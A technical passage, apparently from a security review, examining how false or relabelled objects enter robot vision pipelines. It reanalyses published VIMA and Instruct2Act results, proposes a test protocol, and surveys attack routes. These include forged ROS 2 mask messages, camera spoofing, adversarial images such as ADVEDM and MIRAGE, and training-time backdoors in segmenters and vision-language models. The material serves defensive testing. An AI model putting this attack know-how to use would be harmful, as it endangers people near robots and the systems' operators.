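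In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues also combined the relabelled patch with five ways of rewording the instruction. VIMA's average success rate was 84.5% with the rewordings alone, 50.7% with the patch alone, and 44.5% with both. If the two disturbances caused failures independently, the combined rate would be 84.5% of 50.7%, or about 43%. The combination was therefore no worse on average than independent failures would predict, so it seems reasonable to test patches with unchanged instructions first. However, the worst rewording, which subtly shifted the instruction's meaning, lowered the combined rate to 36.0%.

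In the version of March 2025, the two patches disappear as separate tests. Wu and colleagues report a single disturbance, "Hypothetical Object Insertion", and describe it as adding an object unrelated to the task. For VIMA, the new row is the average of the two old ones:

| Task | VIMA, mean of the two 2024 patch results | VIMA, 2025 row | Instruct2Act, no insertion | Instruct2Act, with insertion |
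|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Manipulation | 82.35 | 82.4 | 47.4 | 41.1 |
| Scene Understanding | 88.35 | 88.4 | 39.6 | 30.9 |
| Sweep without Exceeding | 87.35 | 87.4 | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Pick in order then Restore | 25.65 | 25.7 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

The similarity scores at the harder levels match in the same way. For Visual Manipulation with new combinations, the new row has an SSIM of 0.974, the mean of 0.998 and 0.950, and an action similarity of 0.890, the mean of 0.786 and 0.994. Wu and colleagues evidently regrouped their 2024 runs and did not repeat the experiment.

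The averaging hides the most useful finding of the earlier version. In Scene Understanding, one patch lowered success by 23.3 points and the other didn't lower it at all. The merged row shows an 11.6-point drop from inserting an object, which no condition in the experiment produced. The new description is also misleading, because a relabelled patch carries the ID of an object already in the map, and that can be the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

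### Instruct2Act, with fewer episodes than stated

Object insertion lowered success by an average of 6.3 percentage points over the four tasks for Instruct2Act, the planner that gets its masks from SAM, and by 14.4 points for VIMA. Instruct2Act started from much lower rates, however, and lost a larger share of its successes (23% against 17%), so its smaller drop in points does not mean that it copes better.

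Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for Instruct2Act. Wu and colleagues state that they measured success rates over 150 tasks, but most of the Instruct2Act rates cannot come from 150 episodes. With 150, the rate nearest to 47.4% is 47.3%, and the rates nearest to 13.8% are 13.3% and 14.0%. Many of the published rates do fit samples of 29 or 24:

- In Sweep without Exceeding, 20.7% and 13.8% are 6 and 4 successes out of 29.
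- In Pick in order then Restore, 3.4% is a single success out of 29.
- With new combinations in Visual Manipulation, 58.6% and 55.2% are 17 and 16 out of 29.
- With new objects, 66.7% and 54.2% are 16 and 13 out of 24.

If the samples really were that small, two fewer episodes succeeded in Sweep without Exceeding and one fewer in Pick in order then Restore. With 29 episodes per rate, the average fall of 6.3 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true fall could be zero.

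The undisturbed rates raise a further doubt. In Pick in order then Restore, Instruct2Act's success rate rises from 3.4% at the easiest level to 31.0% and then 54.2% at the harder ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the large language model, which they say matters more as tasks become more complex. That could explain why Instruct2Act overtakes VIMA at the hardest level (54.2% against 6.0%), but it hardly explains why the same planner does so much better on the same task with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones. The difference is too big to be chance, even in samples of 24 and 29, so something else probably changed between the runs. The 2024 text hints at this, because it already contained two of the easiest-level figures for Visual Manipulation (47.4% undisturbed and 12.1% with degraded images). At least some of these results are therefore older than the rest of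 the 2025 paper might suggest.

### A real extra object did little harm

Jiang and colleagues ran their own test, which is close to literal "object addition". They added one more distractor, a real object with no role in the task, to every scene and reran their largest model. The success rates below are averages over all tasks at each level.

| Level | Usual scene | One more object | Fall in points |
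|---|---|---|---|
| New positions | 81.5 | 78.5 | 3.0 |
| New combinations | 81.5 | 78.6 | 2.9 |
| New objects | 78.7 | 72.9 | 5.8 |
| New tasks | 48.6 | 47.8 | 0.8 |

Compared with the 24.2-point drop from relabelling, this suggests that the damage there is more likely to come from changes to the tokens of real objects than from a longer object list. VIMA handles an additional object fairly well, and its training also included occasional false detections.

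The comparison is loose, though. Jiang and colleagues averaged over many tasks, including some on which VIMA does poorly even in normal scenes, while Wu and colleagues chose four. A real object gets a correct box and a matching crop in both camera views, and leaves the other tokens intact unless it hides something. It also takes up space, so some of the three points may come from the arm or the carried object bumping into it, which can't happen with a phantom. A fair comparison would use the same tasks and scenes and put a real object, a complete phantom and a relabelled patch in the same place in turn.

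### A test protocol

The March 2025 version tests only VIMA, from 2022, and Instruct2Act, from 2023. It discusses OpenVLA but doesn't test it, so the reported success rates don't directly measure how policies like OpenVLA perform. Testers can reuse the experiment with better controls.

The test samples a set of scenes in the simulator and saves their random seeds. For each scene, it draws one rectangle on bare table and uses that rectangle in every condition. The conditions below differ in as few ways as possible.

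| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No patch, run twice | How often the result changes by itself |
| Rectangle with an unused ID | The cost of an extra token, if the program makes one |
| Rectangle with the target's ID | The cost of stretching the target |
| Rectangle with the ID of an irrelevant object | The cost of stretching something else |
| White rectangle in the RGB image only | A check on the test software |
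| White rectangle with an unused ID | The cost of a complete phantom, where map and image agree |
| Real white block in the same place | The cost of an actual object |

Adding only the white rectangle serves as a check when the masks come from the simulator and the rectangle touches no object's box, because the planner then receives exactly the same tokens as without it. The results should match the undisturbed runs. If they differ by more than the two undisturbed runs do from each other, something in the test setup is wrong. If a segmenter produces the masks instead, the same condition becomes a real test, and the log should record whether the segmenter reported the rectangle as an object.

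A second round should place the rectangle over the target and then over the container, to measure erasing separately from stretching. The tester also has to decide whether a patch stays in one place for the whole episode or moves at every step, and which camera views include it. Any of these choices is defensible, but mixing them makes the result impossible to interpret.

The conditions that alter IDs don't apply to a policy that takes only a camera image, such as OpenVLA. The undisturbed runs, the white rectangle and the real block still apply, and the white rectangle then tests the policy itself.

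**Number of episodes.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes.

| Without patch | With patch | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | about 50 |
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
| 95% | 90% | about 430 |
| 50% | 40% | about 390 |
| 98.7% | 96.7% | about 890 |

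The last line is the fall that Wu and colleagues measured for white patches in Visual Manipulation. Their 150 episodes were enough to establish the effect of the relabelled patch, but far too few to establish one as small as this. Showing that a patch is harmless also takes enough episodes. Even 150 successes out of 150 in both conditions are consistent with a fall of up to 2.5 points, so a tester should decide how large a loss to rule out before choosing the number of episodes.

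Running every condition on the same scenes makes the test more sensitive, provided the analysis compares the results scene by scene. Suppose a planner succeeds in 75 of 150 undisturbed scenes, and a patch turns 18 of those successes into failures and 3 failures into successes. The success rate falls by 10 points. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the fall could be due to chance. If they are compared scene by scene, the margin is about 6 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. On a real robot nobody can repeat a scene exactly, but marking the positions on the table and alternating between conditions gives some of the same benefit. Alternating also prevents a slow change, such as fading daylight, from affecting one condition more than another.

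Testers who compare many conditions should expect some false alarms. Nine disturbances and four tasks make 36 comparisons, and at the 5% level about two of them would look like real effects even if no disturbance did anything. It helps to name, before the first run, the one or two comparisons that matter. For VIMA, comparing the target's ID with the unused ID is a good choice.

**What to log.** A success rate alone cannot show why a planner failed. For each episode, the log should contain:

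- the seed of the scene, the version of the planner and simulator code, the source of the masks and the number of attempts allowed
- the rectangle, its ID, the camera views that received it and the steps at which it was present
- every box and crop that went into the planner, before and after the change
- the planned pick and place points, with their distances in centimetres from the correct ones
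- which object the arm actually lifted, from the simulator's state or from a video of the real robot
- the kind of failure: nothing lifted, wrong object, wrong place, a collision or no time left

The last entry matters most for safety. An arm that lifts and delivers the wrong object has done something nobody asked for, while one that closes on bare table has only wasted a few seconds. Both count as the same failure in the success rate.

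## Finding where a false object could enter a real robot

Wu and colleagues inserted their patches by changing VIMA's code. On a real robot, anyone with that much access could send the arm wrong commands directly, so phantom objects matter mainly if someone with less access, or an ordinary fault, could produce them. Someone without access to the software can add a white rectangle to the camera image by putting a sheet of paper on the table. Relabelling the segmentation map is harder because it requires control of the program that makes the masks or of the messages that carry them. Many robots send those messages through ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software and tools. By default, ROS 2 does not check who sent a message. Its optional security features do, but they cannot verify that a mask is correct.

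### Six places where the data can change

The table follows the data from the tabletop to the planner in a robot whose segmenter computes the masks from the camera image. "Agree" means that the map and the planner's copy of the image show the same objects.

| Place | Access an attacker needs | Patch it permits | Do map and image agree afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A chance to put something in view | White, as a real object | Yes, if the segmenter reports the object |
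| Camera sensor | A line of sight to the lens, or a position near the camera | Roughly white, without clean edges | Often, but neither matches the table |
| Image in transit | The camera's connection, or the network that carries the image | White | Depends on which program receives the altered copy |
| Segmentation service | Control of the program, its model file or its computer | Relabelled | No |
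| Mask message | The ability to send or alter messages on the robot's network | Relabelled | No |
| Planner | Control of its code or its computer | Both | Only if the attacker makes them match |

A sheet of white paper on the table is a real object, so a segmenter is correct to report it. The planner makes an error if it treats the sheet as something solid. A projector could cast a similar shape on the table without any physical object being there.

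An image altered in transit is a more complicated case because a robot often uses the same image twice, once to find the masks and once to cut out the crops, as Instruct2Act does. If an attacker paints a white rectangle into the image before either use, the segmenter may report an object there, and its crop will be white. The map and the image will then match, even though the object does not exist.

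If the rectangle appears only in the planner's copy of the camera image, it can only spoil crops, as in the white-patch tests by Wu and colleagues. If it appears only in the segmenter's copy, the map may contain an object where the planner's image shows bare table. The planner then receives much the same input as if the attacker had added a patch with an unused ID to the map, although the attacker did not edit any mask. A test report should state which program received the altered image.

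Someone who can change both the image and the masks can make them match, and so could get past a defence that compares the two. On an unprotected ROS 2 network, a program that can send false masks can usually send false images as well.

### Interference with the camera

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes attacks on a robot's sensors from attacks on the model that interprets the data. Sensor attacks include spoofing, which feeds the sensor a false signal, and jamming, which drowns out the real one. The survey lists navigation failure, loss of situational awareness and system malfunction as possible results.

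The most relevant work on phantom objects in the survey is HitM, short for "human in the middle", from 2024. In its threat model, the attacker intercepts camera data before the operating system processes them. HitM was tested against object detectors in the driving simulator CARLA and on a standard photo collection, but not on a robot arm. The tests also assumed full knowledge of the detector, which an attacker may not have. But where the attack happens matters for any detector, because ROS 2 can protect an image only once a program has turned it into a message. An image altered before then would still receive a valid signature.

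Strong light or electrical interference would probably wash out part of the picture or add noise rather than produce a neat white rectangle. These effects are closer to the noise and colour filters that Wu and colleagues tested than to their white patch. Those tests used masks from the simulator, so noise in the picture could not damage the masks. On a real robot, the segmenter would have to make its masks from the noisy picture, so the harm could well be greater.

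VLAs depend on the picture even more directly, since most of them receive no masks. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which noise, changes in brightness and misleading visual prompts significantly reduced manipulation accuracy. It also describes tests by Liu and colleagues that changed the lighting and the objects' position or shape without knowledge of the model's internals. These results show that VLAs are sensitive to the kinds of change that interference would cause, but not how easily someone could cause such changes in a working camera. For that evidence, a tester could start with *Phantom Menace*, a study of VLAs under physical sensor attacks that *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) cites.

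A second camera helps if the attacker can reach only one of the two. Similarly, a patch in one of VIMA's two views leaves the other view's tokens unchanged.

### What MoveIt Pro accepted from a segmentation server

MoveIt Pro once had an interface that shows how much a robot can take on trust. In version 6, a program for the robot could request masks from an *action server*, a separate ROS 2 program that receives a request, works on it and returns a result. As PickNik describes it, users wrote this server themselves, typically in Python, and could put any segmentation model behind it. PickNik's own example used Mask R-CNN. The sequence was:

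1. `GetImage` took the latest RGB image from a camera stream.
2. `GetMasks2DAction` sent the image to the server and received a list of masks.
3. `GetMasks3DFromMasks2D` used the masks to cut pieces out of a *point cloud*, the set of 3D points that a depth camera measures.
4. `GetGraspableObjectsFromMasks3D` turned each piece into an object for the robot to grasp, by default with a box-shaped volume around it.

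The robot could then use the shapes and positions of these objects to plan its movements.

PickNik's *moveit_studio::behaviors::GetMasks2DAction Class Reference* lists the filters available in step 2. A user can restrict the object classes, specify points in the image, limit how far masks overlap, and set a minimum and maximum area. These filters remove implausible masks, but a false mask can easily be plausible. The relabelled patch from the earlier example covers 3% of the image and the real block 1.2%, so an area limit that rejects the patch but keeps the block would also keep a false mask the size of the block. A false mask on bare table would pass the overlap limit because it overlaps nothing. The reference page does not specify where the filtering happens. If the server does it, a forged reply would skip the filters.

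Neither the tutorial nor the reference page describes a check on any of the following:

- that the masks came from the intended server
- that the server computed them from the image it had just received
- that each mask covered an object and not bare table
- that the class and confidence score of each detection were right

Step 3 did not receive the image, so it could not use the image to catch the error. PickNik's *GetMasks3DFromMasks2D Class* lists the step's inputs as the point cloud, the masks and the camera data.

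The point cloud limits what a false mask can do. A mask on bare table selects points on the table, so the resulting object is almost flat. To create a phantom that stands up from the table, an attacker would also have to change the depth data.

A stretched mask is more dangerous. Suppose the block's mask also includes the distant patch from the earlier example, and the top-down image covers exactly the 0.5 by 1 metre workspace. A box around all the selected points, aligned with the table's edges, would be about 70 by 20 centimetres and as tall as the block. A robot that treats that box as an obstacle has to steer around a large volume that is mostly air.

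A robot that aims for the centre of the points would also miss. The current version of the tutorial includes such a method, which PickNik demonstrates by grasping a kettle. With one point per pixel, the block contributes 400 points around column 49.5 and the patch 1,000 points around column 199.5, so their mean lies at

$$\frac{400 \times 49.5 + 1000 \times 199.5}{1400} \approx 157.$$

That spot is bare table, about 107 columns or 42 centimetres from the block. The error is larger than the 80-column error in VIMA because the mean gives the patch more weight than the smaller block.

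MoveIt Pro's masks also differ from a segmentation map because each mask is a separate message, so adding pixels to the block's mask takes none away from the bowl's. PickNik documents a step that measures an object's box and area from the non-zero pixels of a single mask. In ROS's *SegmentationMask*, one image holds all the objects, and each pixel value points to an entry in a list of classes. A relabelled patch there would have the same effects as in VIMA's map. A value with no entry in the list would test how the receiving program handles errors.

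The worked case is now out of date. PickNik's *8.4.0* (2025), the notes for the release of 22 July 2025, records the removal of `GetMasks2DAction` as "non-functional". MoveIt Pro already had a built-in alternative, a step that segments whatever the user clicks on, which PickNik's *7.0.0* (2025) had introduced that January. Running the model inside MoveIt Pro removes the exchange with an outside server, but the image still arrives as a message from a camera stream.

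PickNik explains that another built-in step runs SAM2 on a grid of points, removes overlapping masks and separates disconnected pieces. If a mask had been extended to include a distant patch, this would split the patch off again. But the step cleans up only the masks it has computed itself, so it would not correct changes made to them afterwards.

Users can still connect an outside segmenter. PickNik's *Core Behaviors for MoveIt Pro API Reference* describes how to write custom steps that call ROS 2 actions or services, or read messages from a stream. For actions, PickNik's *ActionClientBehaviorBase Class Template* makes the code that checks a result optional. Without it, MoveIt Pro accepts any result that the server marks as successful. The default also sets no time limit, so the robot can wait indefinitely if the server never replies. Anyone who writes a custom step for masks should add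 both a time limit and a result check.

### Forging a message in ROS 2

ROS 2 programs, called nodes, exchange data over named channels called topics. Each node has a domain ID, a number that separates groups of robots on one network but does not act as a password. According to the ROS documentation, nodes with the same domain ID can freely find each other and send messages. All nodes use domain 0 unless someone changes it.

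According to *Privadome* (2022), a paper on protecting people's privacy from delivery drones, ROS 2 on its own does not authenticate senders or encrypt messages, and any application can publish or subscribe to any topic. The paper links these properties to published attacks that forged or intercepted messages. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes similar weaknesses in the first generation of ROS, which had no authentication in its central node and sent all topics as plain text. This made eavesdropping and injecting messages trivial.

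These findings concern messages in general. They extend easily to masks, which are ordinary ROS messages, but the details depend on how the robot gets its masks. If the segmenter publishes them on a topic, a second program can publish there too. The genuine masks keep arriving, so the planner may receive true and false ones in turn, and an operator could notice the extra sender. If the robot requests masks from an action server, the attacker has to answer in the server's place or alter its reply on the way. A tester can try answering in the server's place by starting a harmless second server under the same name and recording which server's masks the robot uses.

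An attacker first has to reach the robot's messages, and the default settings may prevent that. By default, PickNik configures MoveIt Pro to communicate only with programs on the same computer. An attacker would then need to run a program on that computer, which requires far more access than connecting to the laboratory's network. PickNik also offers a setting for two computers. A team that moves its segmentation model to a second computer has to give up the default, and the messages that carry the masks then cross the network.

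### What authentication and encryption add

ROS 2 can protect against forged messages, but each team has to set this up. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three protections, which come from the security standard of DDS, the messaging layer beneath ROS 2. Authentication uses digital signatures to verify each participant's identity. Access control limits which participants a program can discover and how it may communicate with them. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones. The SROS2 tools create the necessary keys and permission files.

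For a mask-based planner, the most useful rule would allow only the segmentation program to publish masks and only the camera program to publish images. A stranger on the network could then no longer insert a relabelled patch, which is the easiest route in the table. A team that sends masks between computers has little excuse for leaving that route open.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports, however, that Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS2 in 2022 that let unauthorized participants keep access despite the security measures. One flaw concerns discovery, the process by which programs find each other. The worry for masks would be that an old segmentation server could still publish them after its owner had withdrawn its permission.

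An attacker who controls the computer can also defeat the scheme. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) point out in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* that DDS security assumes a secure operating system and does not keep checking that the software it depends on is intact. They exploited this by running a program that spied on OpenSSL, the encryption library, and by manipulating the file that specifies where the sensitive data are. Later versions may have made these particular attacks harder, but the assumption is difficult to avoid because a signature made on a compromised computer looks the same as any other.

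People also make mistakes when they set up the system. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the tools, notes that the complexity of ROS 2 security leaves room for human error, for example in distributing the access-control files. A tester should therefore try to publish a mask from a program that has no permission to do so, which takes a few minutes, rather than rely on an assurance that security is enabled.

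The overhead of protecting messages depends on their size and number. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* warns of extra overhead per message when a robot combines security with guaranteed delivery, above all for control messages sent 100 to 1,000 times a second. Robots usually send masks much less often. A map of VIMA's size, with one byte per pixel, takes 33 kilobytes, and a robot may need only a few per task. The camera produces far more data, about 83 megabytes a second for an uncompressed colour stream of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 images a second. A team that cannot protect everything could begin with the masks, but an attacker could then still paint a white patch into the image.

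None of these protections can verify that a mask is correct. A false mask will still have a valid signature if the segmenter mistook a shadow for an object, or if an attacker replaced the segmenter's model or trained it to respond to a hidden trigger.

### Accidents that look like attacks

An ordinary fault can give the planner the same input as an attack. A segmenter can produce a stretched box by merging two neighbouring objects into one mask, or a phantom by labelling a reflection as an object.

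The messages can also go wrong by accident. If two robots on one network both use domain 0 and the same topic names, one can receive the other's masks. The ROS documentation recommends separate domain IDs to avoid this. A mask can arrive late and show where the block was before somebody moved it. Lossy compression can create false IDs in a segmentation map, as blending can. Encryption would help only with the mix-up between robots.

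There is stronger evidence for accidental false objects than for deliberate attacks. Segmentation errors are common enough that Instruct2Act needs a step to clean them up, while concern about deliberate mask tampering is based on what the software permits, not on a recorded incident. It therefore makes sense for most teams to measure the segmenter's own errors first.

The random patches used by Wu and colleagues don't represent attacks or accidents well, because an attacker would choose the target and accidental false objects aren't random rectangles. Accidental ones probably cluster where objects touch, surfaces are shiny or the light is poor. A team can learn how often they occur only by running its own segmenter on its own scenes.

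To help narrow down the cause of a failure, the robot should save the image as it left the camera, the image the segmenter received, the masks the segmenter sent and the masks that reached the planner. An investigator can then run a clean copy of the segmenter on the image the original received.

| What the saved data show | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The planner received different masks from those the segmenter sent | The messages: a second sender, tampering or a conversion error |
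| The masks match, but the clean copy produces different ones | The segmentation service, or a mask that belongs to an earlier image |
| The clean copy repeats the false mask, and the two saved images differ | The image in transit |
| The clean copy repeats the false mask, and the two images match | The scene, the camera or the segmentation model |

This comparison locates the fault but cannot show whether it was deliberate, since a programming error and a careful attacker can leave the same traces. An attacker who controls the computer where the robot stores its data can also rewrite the saved files along with the masks, so at least one copy should be kept on another machine.

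## Testing whether the vision model can be made to report an absent object

An attacker who cannot edit the segmentation map can still alter the image so that the segmenter marks an object that isn't there. Researchers have done this to several kinds of vision model, mostly using stored images and some inside knowledge of the model. When they attacked a model that had already been trained, adding an object was usually harder than erasing one. None of the tests below used VIMA or Instruct2Act, so a tester can use them to decide what to try on those planners but not to predict the result.

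### What the attacker is solving for

Let $f$ be a segmenter that gives every pixel $p$ of an image $x$ a label. The attacker picks a region $R$ of background, such as a stretch of bare table, and a label $t$, such as "block", and then looks for a change $\delta$ to the image with

$$f(x+\delta)_p = t \ \text{ for } p \in R, \qquad f(x+\delta)_p = f(x)_p \ \text{ for } p \notin R, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

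The condition inside $R$ creates the phantom object, the condition outside $R$ keeps the real objects unchanged in the output, and the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to the image hard to see. Few attacks satisfy the conditions at every pixel. Attackers usually combine the conditions into a single score and improve it in many small steps, using the model's gradients, which show how each input pixel affects the output.

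Wu and colleagues painted a white patch into the image without adjusting it to the model's responses. The patch can change a pixel's brightness by more than 100 of the 255 steps, but only inside one rectangle. A change optimised against the model can alter every pixel, each by only a few steps. A segmenter that passes a hundred tests with white rectangles may therefore still fail on an optimised change that nobody would notice.

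The two tests also differ in what counts as an error. A segmenter that reports a white rectangle has found something a person can see too. If it reports a block on a table that looks bare, it is wrong, and the planner receives much the same input as when a patch is relabelled with an unused ID. Instruct2Act may be harder to mislead than VIMA, because one altered image would have to fool both SAM and CLIP.

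### A cup that only the planner sees

The test closest to a tabletop robot is in *ADVEDM* (2025), which attacks vision-language models that read an image and an instruction and write a plan in words. Another program turns the plan into commands for the arm. Earlier attacks scrambled the model's whole reading of the image, so the model found none of the objects in the instruction and reported an error, and the robot did nothing. ADVEDM changes the reading of one object and tries to preserve everything else. The ADVEDM-R variant removes an object's meaning from the image, and ADVEDM-A adds the meaning of an absent object.

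The attacker needs access to the model's image and text encoder, which is often a public one such as CLIP, but not to the language model behind it. Changes to the image are limited to 8/255, which by convention means at most 8 brightness steps per pixel.

For the robot test, the researchers took 100 photographs of objects on a desktop and wrote instructions that each involved at least two objects. They attacked four models, including EmbodiedGPT, a model designed for robots. Attacks meant to remove an object succeeded in 68.8% of cases, and attacks meant to add one succeeded in 64.5%. Language models judged an attack successful if the written plan was what would be expected had the object really vanished or appeared. The researchers also connected the models to a real UR robot arm, but mainly to demonstrate the attacks, so the percentages seem to describe plans rather than completed movements.

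One example shows why an added object can matter more than a missing one. The instruction was to take a CD off a toy car and put a toy person on a triangle. When the triangle was removed from the model's reading of the scene, the model planned to lift the CD and wait for instructions. When a cup was added, it planned to lift the CD and put the toy person into the cup. A robot following this plan would release the toy over an empty spot on the desk.

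To act on the added cup, the robot would first need its position, which ADVEDM does not provide. The cup is present only in the model's overall reading of the image and has no mask or box. If the robot uses a separate detector to locate the cup, the detector may not find it. For Instruct2Act, the result is relevant to the step where CLIP names objects, but it does not show whether SAM would produce a mask on bare table.

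The attack also disturbs other objects more than a reader might expect from the word "fine-grained" in the paper's title. On 1,000 everyday photographs, the models' descriptions kept 71.6% of the other objects after an addition and 66.7% after a removal, compared with only 11% to 19% for older attacks. But a model may also mention different objects when it describes the same photograph twice, so without a figure for unaltered photographs, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss comes from the attack.

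All of these attacks changed digital images. In the physical world, an attacker would have to intercept the image between the camera and the model, and *ADVEDM* acknowledges that this offers limited flexibility.

### Why pixel noise removed road boundaries but did not add them

A test from driving research traces the effect of false objects through to a planner. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attack MapTR, a model that turns images from a car's six cameras into a map of road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings. The map is a list of lines rather than a segmentation map, but a planner relies on it just as VIMA relies on its list of objects.

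Wang and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on real driving scenes to redraw a road with different shadows, wet patches or surface textures, rather than adding noise to the picture. A fixed road layout keeps the lanes in place. MIRAGE then searches for a version that MapTR maps incorrectly. Wang and colleagues compared it with two older attacks, ordinary pixel noise and a printed-looking patch at the roadside, on 100 scenes where the goal was to remove boundaries and 100 where the goal was to add them. All three attacks had full access to MapTR.

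| Attack | Change in boundaries per scene when removing | Change when adding |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | −5.9 | −1.8 |
| Roadside patch | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| MIRAGE | −4.7 | +1.9 |

Pixel noise was the best method for removing boundaries and the worst for adding them. Wang and colleagues explain that noise disrupts the boundaries MapTR already detects but does not build up the connected features of a new one. To remove a boundary, an attacker only has to lower its confidence score below MapTR's threshold of 0.3, and almost any disruption along the line will help. A new boundary needs a score above the threshold and a series of points that form a plausible line, often across more than one camera. A long shadow already looks a bit like such a line. Steering MIRAGE towards shadows or wet roads raised the gain from 1.88 boundaries per scene to 2.10 and 2.15 respectively, but did not improve removal.

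Part of the result may have another explanation. Wang and colleagues' objective for adding a boundary also includes a term that suppresses competing detections. If the pixel attack used the same objective, it may have created the intended line in some scenes while deleting several real ones, which would still lower the total. A tester cannot tell this from a count of all boundaries, or whether MIRAGE's extra boundaries appeared at the chosen position, for example six metres ahead of the car. Testers should record whether an object appeared in the target region as well as how many objects the model detected.

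ADVEDM-A can add an object using small pixel changes. It only has to shift a model's general interpretation of the image, which probably requires less structure than a line in the right place. Results for a segmenter could fall anywhere between these two cases.

The false boundaries mostly survived two simple filters. Wang and colleagues passed the attacked images through JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generator to clean it up. The numbers below show the average number of boundaries per scene.

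| Attack and aim | Clean image | Attacked | After JPEG | After median filter | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, removing | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| MIRAGE, removing | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| MIRAGE, adding | 8.97 | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |
| Roadside patch, adding | 8.97 | 8.91 | 8.97 | 8.94 | 8.96 |

The median filter undid about 80% of the damage from pixel noise, but only about a third of MIRAGE's removals and a third of its additions. DiffPure eliminated about three quarters of the additions. In the last row, which serves as a control, neither the patch nor the filters applied afterwards changed the count much, so the changes in the row above are probably not a side effect of filtering. However, MIRAGE's search did not take the filters into account, and an attacker who knew that a robot used DiffPure could probably do better.

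Wang and colleagues also tried a physical version, in which two of them chalked the rough shape of MIRAGE's patterns on a private road and drove over it again. In the test for adding a boundary, MapTR reported a nonexistent pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a nonexistent boundary on the right. This is weak evidence that the attack can control which false object appears, because the aim was a boundary and the clearest result was a crossing. They describe no comparison with arbitrary chalk marks, so perhaps any drawing on that road would have caused false detections. They call the test a proof of concept, which seems right.

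### False objects learned in training

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can train the model to make a chosen error, instead of searching for an image that the finished model gets wrong. In a *backdoor* attack, some training images contain a trigger, such as a small faint circle, together with false labels. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then produces the output the attacker chose. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, note that earlier work on segmentation backdoors focused on making objects disappear into the background. They also tested the opposite, which they call a background-to-object attack.

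Three segmenters were trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, to label road as car whenever the trigger was present. The attack succeeded at rates of 96% to 98%, the highest of the four basic types compared. The paper's discussion suggests that these rates are percentages of pixels, not scenes. Because the attack swaps one class for another, a high rate may mean that most of the road was labeled as car, not that a car-shaped mask appeared in an empty lane. A planner that checks mask size might reject such a large mask.

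The choice of road and car also favours the attack. The two classes were the second closest of all pairs in the segmenter's internal features, and both are common in driving scenes. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make objects of different classes disappear into the road, the success rate ranged from 94% for cars to 1% for trains, which are rare in the data, with people at 75%. In the main comparison, they tested only one pair for adding objects, so 98% is better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

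Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attacks largely preserve accuracy on clean images, but the result for PSPNet, one of the three segmenters, contradicts this. Its score fell from 0.589 without a backdoor to 0.498 with the background-to-object backdoor, where 1 means perfect overlap with the true regions. A team that compared the model with a trusted copy would notice that drop. ConvNeXt-T's score fell only from 0.632 to 0.626, which is too small a drop to notice.

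Training the backdoored model further on 10% of the clean data lowered the background-to-object rate from 98% to 58%, but training it on 1% left the rate at 98%. Removing the network's least active channels had almost no effect, and methods for detecting the poisoned images did little better than guessing.

The SAM family supplies masks to Instruct2Act and several newer systems. Its masks have no class labels, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to work without them. On photographs of laboratory vessels and their contents, the trigger produced false masks at a rate of 91.7%, erased real ones at 90.8% and distorted them at 91.3%. These differences are too small to rank the three attacks. It is unclear which version they tested, because they call the model SAM but cite the SAM 2 paper next to the results. The backdoor is introduced through training, so a team that downloads SAM from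 its developers and uses it unchanged is not exposed to poisoned data of its own, but a team that tunes it on images from an outside supplier may be.

This experiment does not represent how SAM models respond to attacks in general. Other work has altered the image rather than the model, though the two examples these papers cite both appear to aim at erasing objects. *DarkSAM* (2024) is designed to make SAM segment nothing, and *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) attacks SAM2. Physical tests are scarce for ordinary segmenters too. All three semantic segmentation entries in Li and colleagues' overview of visual attacks work on digital images.

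SAM is meant to segment anything that stands out, so a mask on a stain or a shadow isn't necessarily a mistake. A tester has to decide beforehand which masks count as phantom objects, and should run the model on pictures of an empty table to see how many of these it produces without an attack.

A compromised vision module can misdirect a robot even when every detection is right. *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden module between a robot's language planner and its vision model. When an everyday object chosen as the trigger, such as a yellow CD, appears in the camera image, the module changes the names of the objects that the vision model has to find. It can turn "put rubbish in bin" into "put bin in rubbish", or replace the bin with a target of the attacker's choice. The vision model then correctly locates the objects in the altered request. Comparing masks with the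 image would not reveal the attack, because the masks are accurate. A tester would have to compare the names that leave the planner with those that reach the vision model.

### Is adding harder than erasing?

The table lists the results where the same researchers tried both. Rates in different rows measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | What the attacker has | Erasing | Adding |
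|---|---|---|---|
| *ADVEDM*, everyday photographs | The model's encoder | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| ADVEDM, two driving collections | The model's encoder | 74.5% and 80.8% | 71.5% and 76.3% |
| ADVEDM, robot arm | The model's encoder | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ADVEDM, commercial models | Other public encoders | 57.7% | About 40% |
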